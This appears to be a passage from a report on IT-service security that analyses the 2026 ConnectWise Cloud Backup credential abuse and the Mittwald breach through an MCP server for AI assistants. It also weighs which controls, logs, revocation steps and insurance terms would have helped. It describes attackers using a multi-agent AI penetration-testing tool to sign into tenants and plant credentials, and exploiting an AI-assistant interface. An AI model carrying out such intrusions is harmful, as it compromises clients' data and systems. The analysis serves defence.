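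Insurers have little loss history to price from, and agents' failures may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million in any year is below 1 in 500. If all the clients use one model and a single fault hits them together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. To limit that exposure, the insurer has to know which model each client's agent runs on, and many clients could not tell the insurer that.

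## What the ConnectWise and Mittwald breaches of autumn 2026 tested

Insurers fear a single fault that hits many clients at once. Thousands of service firms use ConnectWise products, and in October 2026 intruders obtained the credentials of a ConnectWise backup application and tried them on more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants. Three weeks later the German web host Mittwald disclosed that an attacker had entered through a server the company ran for customers' AI assistants.

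### One application in many tenants

ConnectWise Cloud Backup, formerly SkyKick, copies a client's email and files from Microsoft 365 so the client can restore them. Once an administrator approves it in the client's tenant, it signs in by itself. Cloud Backup is conventional software, but it has the same kind of standing access that the hospital's night agent would need.

The application proved its identity to Microsoft with credentials that ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) describes as shared. Anyone who held them could request access to any tenant that had approved the application, without a client's password or a code from someone's phone. In *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026), David Raissipour, the company's chief technology officer, explains that the attackers could also bypass ConnectWise's servers by posing as the application and connecting to each tenant directly.

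Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft made the link by matching internet addresses published by ConnectWise with its own investigations. ConnectWise agrees, but it relied partly on Microsoft's information, so its agreement adds little independent support.

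Accounts of when the breach began differ by a day. ConnectWise says it discovered the problem on 14 October, but Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, says the group turned to ConnectWise on 15 October. ConnectWise told clients to search their logs from 13 October, which fits the earlier date better.

### The shutdown and the return

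ConnectWise's first public notice, on the evening of 16 October (UTC), mentioned only attempts at unauthorized access. About eleven hours later, at 05:01 on 17 October, the company announced that it was shutting off Cloud Backup's access to clients' tenants. At 07:00 it disabled seven application identities. It also suspended two connected services, one for security monitoring and one for managing users and licences. Raissipour told Kovar that more than 2,300 service firms lost the backup service.

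ConnectWise found no sign that anyone had compromised the stored backups, but for eleven days clients generally could not restore from them or make new ones. Backups and restores began to return on 28 October through a new application, which an administrator had to approve in every tenant. Each approval took five to ten minutes, according to *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026), so a firm with 120 clients would have needed 10 to 20 hours.

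The new application has no stored secret for a thief to copy. Microsoft issues it short-lived tokens through a trust relationship set up in advance. An intruder who controlled ConnectWise's systems might still be able to request those tokens, which would carry whatever permissions clients had approved.

On 18 November ConnectWise called its investigation complete. The next day it finished restoring the service but said this did not conclude the investigation. ConnectWise did not explain in either notice how the attackers got the credentials. Raissipour said that a couple of accounts in a test environment had lacked a second sign-in check, but he did not say that the attackers had used those accounts.

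ConnectWise had a separate incident in November involving its remote access product, ScreenConnect. Security companies reported break-ins at nearly 50 organizations, and ConnectWise linked the break-ins to another company's extension (Greig, 2026, *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*). The Cloud Backup figures should not include these victims.

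### How many tenants, and how fast

| Figure | Source of the count | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 tenants | Microsoft | Tenants the attackers tried to enter with ConnectWise's credentials | How many they entered |
| More than 1,000 tenants | Huntress, a security company | Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure | How many of these Microsoft also counted |
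| More than 300 tenants | Huntress | Tenants where a sign-in appeared to succeed | How many gave real access |
| More than 2,300 service firms | ConnectWise | Firms that lost the backup service | Whether anyone entered their clients' tenants |

Jonathan Semon of Huntress cautioned that some of the 300 tenants did not contain the application, so a "success" there gave no access (Burke, 2026, *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*). Microsoft found further activity after sign-in at "multiple" customers but did not say how many. Dustin Bolander, who runs a service firm and a company that insures such firms, told Burke that nobody will ever know how many tenants the attackers breached.

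The figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which many reports attribute to the attackers, is best documented for an earlier campaign. In the four days to 14 October, Storm-0940 tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations, without success. Kapko reports more than 151,000 failed attempts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. The average was only about 26 a minute.

Microsoft also wrote that the group reached the 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts a minute. The two campaigns may have peaked at the same speed, or Microsoft may have carried over the earlier figure. Greig gives that rate for the ConnectWise attack, along with 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October, nearly all of them lockouts. Those details fit the password campaign, because accounts lock after wrong guesses and the ConnectWise attackers had valid credentials.

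The exact rate matters little to clients, because even at 290 attempts a minute, a tenth of the reported speed, the attackers could have tried all 2,250 tenants once in under eight minutes.

### How much the AI did

The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. It coordinates several AI agents and works with any model. Greig reports that in October its developer said criminals had misused it and that he would release no more versions. People who already had a copy could keep using it.

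Microsoft gives the agents a large role, saying that in some tenants they continued after signing in, exploring the system, adding credentials to applications, and changing groups and privileged roles. The security company Huntress considers its data consistent with Microsoft's, but its account, *AI, Scripts, Operator*, describes "scripted tooling, steered by an operator".

The two descriptions differ mainly in emphasis. A simple script is enough to try one credential on 2,250 tenants. Choosing which application to tamper with in an unfamiliar tenant takes more judgement, but either an agent or a person could do it. A tenant's log records the resulting command but not who or what chose it. In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reported that six named groups had used the program to accelerate their "existing workflows", which is closer to Huntress's wording.

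Most of the group's attempts in the wider campaign failed, but its speed is still worrying. In several cases it gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after first targeting an organization.

### What disconnecting the application left behind

Disabling the seven identities stopped new sign-ins through them. Tokens Microsoft had already issued could keep working until they expired, and any changes the attackers had made inside a tenant remained.

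If the attackers used the backup application to add their own credential to the hospital's payroll application, Microsoft's cloud would accept them as the payroll application even after ConnectWise had disabled its own identities. They could also have given another account administrator rights or set a mailbox to forward its messages. Someone would have to find and remove each change separately.

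ConnectWise could not do this itself because it had no access to the logs inside clients' tenants. Whoever administered each tenant had to do it, usually the service firm or the client's own staff. ConnectWise asked resellers that had sold the service to pass the instructions on. Service firms also had to check their own tenants, since an account there might have access to many clients. ConnectWise held training sessions every two hours to show them how.

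The records were easy to miss because Microsoft's default sign-ins page leaves out the separate log for application identities. Tenants normally kept these logs for seven days with a free licence and 30 days with a paid one. On a free licence, the entries for 14 October would have expired around the 21st, about three days after ConnectWise published its detailed guide, and upgrading after they expired would not have restored them.

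Even a complete log might not show what the attackers had taken. A backup application reads large amounts of email and files every day, so theft through it can look like a routine backup. Clients with dormant SkyKick connections also had to search, though some may have stopped using the service long before.

### The breach at Mittwald

Mittwald hosts websites for web agencies, which often build and maintain sites for their own clients. It ran a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its platform for managing websites. An attacker exploited a flaw in that server and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald took eight days to notice, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026).

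Mittwald disclosed the breach on 7 November. It was unclear whether the flaw lay in the company's own code or in open-source MCP software, which other companies might use. The attacker had first tested the flaw in October, while web hosts were rushing to fix serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Managing director Robert Meyer said the attacker had also disguised the access attempts and created diversions.

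Meyer believed that the attacker had used AI because some steps that would take a person much longer were only seconds apart. Martin notes that an ordinary script can work that fast too, and that Mittwald offered no other evidence. The evidence that the attacker used AI is therefore much weaker at Mittwald than at ConnectWise, where Microsoft identified a particular program.

### Which controls would have helped

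In both breaches, attackers did the harm, not a service firm's own agent. The breaches test the accounts, connections and logs that maintenance agents depend on. They don't show how often these agents make mistakes, whether they follow instructions, or whether a technician would catch a bad deletion before approving it. The table gives the likely effect of each control described earlier. The verdicts for Mittwald are less certain because the company had not said exactly what the flaw allowed.

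| Control | ConnectWise | Mittwald |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing software builds | No effect, since the attackers used stolen credentials | No effect, since identical builds would contain the same flaw |
| Narrow, temporary roles for technicians | No effect on the application's own permissions | Little effect if the flaw bypassed staff accounts |
| A second sign-in check | No effect on application sign-ins, but it might have protected ConnectWise's staff accounts | Little effect if the flaw bypassed sign-in |
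| A separate credential for each client | Could have limited the spread, unless the thief took the whole store | Could have limited the spread if mStudio checked each one |
| External IDs | Little effect, since a thief inside the supplier could probably copy them | Not designed for a flaw of this kind |
| Credentials with no copyable secret | Might have prevented the attack | Little effect if the flaw bypassed credentials |
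| Narrower permissions | Could have prevented some changes, but not the reading of backed-up data | Could have limited the damage if mStudio enforced them |
| A signed delegation chain | Would have documented the application's access, but not the thief behind it | Would have documented requests that carried a valid token |
| A person's approval for risky changes | Could have prevented new credentials and roles if each tenant required it | Could have prevented some changes if mStudio required it |
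| Fast revocation | Could have shortened the attack | Could have shortened it only after someone noticed |
| Logs | Documented sign-ins, and alerts could have shortened the attack | Documented the attacker's speed, and alerts could have shortened the eight days |
| Disconnected backups | Would have let clients restore data during the outage | Would have helped repair damaged projects |

**Permissions.** A backup application has to read mailboxes, so narrower permissions could not have protected the email it copied. But it should not need to change administrators' roles or add credentials to other applications. ConnectWise's Cloud Management service handled users and licences, which requires some control over accounts. A client that wanted only backups would have been safer approving only the backup application, if the supplier offered that choice.

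The hospital might want to let its maintenance agent sign in only from the service firm's known internet addresses. Microsoft offers sign-in rules for application identities, but ConnectWise warned that they cover only certain applications registered in the client's own tenant, not another company's application that serves many tenants. A vendor's maintenance agent could easily be one of these multi-tenant applications, and the client would then depend on the vendor to protect the agent's credential.

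A rule inside each client's tenant would have applied to the attackers as well as to ConnectWise's software. A gateway at ConnectWise could have inspected every request from that software and still missed the attackers, who connected directly to Microsoft. If the hospital's tenant had required a person to approve every new application credential, for instance, the attackers could still have read email through the backup application, but they would have found it harder to leave themselves another way in.

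**Revocation.** ConnectWise could withdraw the application's access everywhere at once, but it did so 53 to 77 hours after discovering the problem, depending on the time of day on 14 October. With a delay that long, cutting a token's life from an hour to five minutes would have made little difference. A supplier also needs authority to act before it has finished investigating, even when that means shutting off a service that thousands of firms rely on.

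After the shutdown, each tenant needed a way to cancel everything the stolen identity had created. The cascades described earlier follow recorded delegations, but an intruder who adds a credential doesn't record it as a delegation. The tenant would have to use its audit log to connect that credential to the stolen identity.

The application normally connected from private addresses within Microsoft's cloud, so an alert for connections from any other address could have exposed the intruders early. ConnectWise could also have given each client a list of its backup jobs. A sign-in with no matching job would have been suspicious, much like the forged sign-ins of 2020. Neither side could compare sign-ins with jobs alone, because ConnectWise couldn't see the clients' logs and the clients would have needed its job records.

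Mittwald had a simpler clue, which was that the attacker's steps came only seconds apart. But customers' AI assistants also work quickly, so on a server built for them, an alert based on speed alone would often be a false alarm. An alert triggered when one source reached many customers' projects would probably have been more useful.

**Contracts and insurance.** ConnectWise issued its first public notice roughly 42 to 66 hours after it discovered the problem. A contract requiring notice within 24 hours would have given clients at least 18 more hours to save their logs. The usual wording of a cyber policy fits an intrusion better than an agent's mistake, because an intrusion involves unauthorized access. But a client that paid for a thorough search and found nothing might struggle to recover the cost from its insurer, because it could not show that anyone had entered its tenant.
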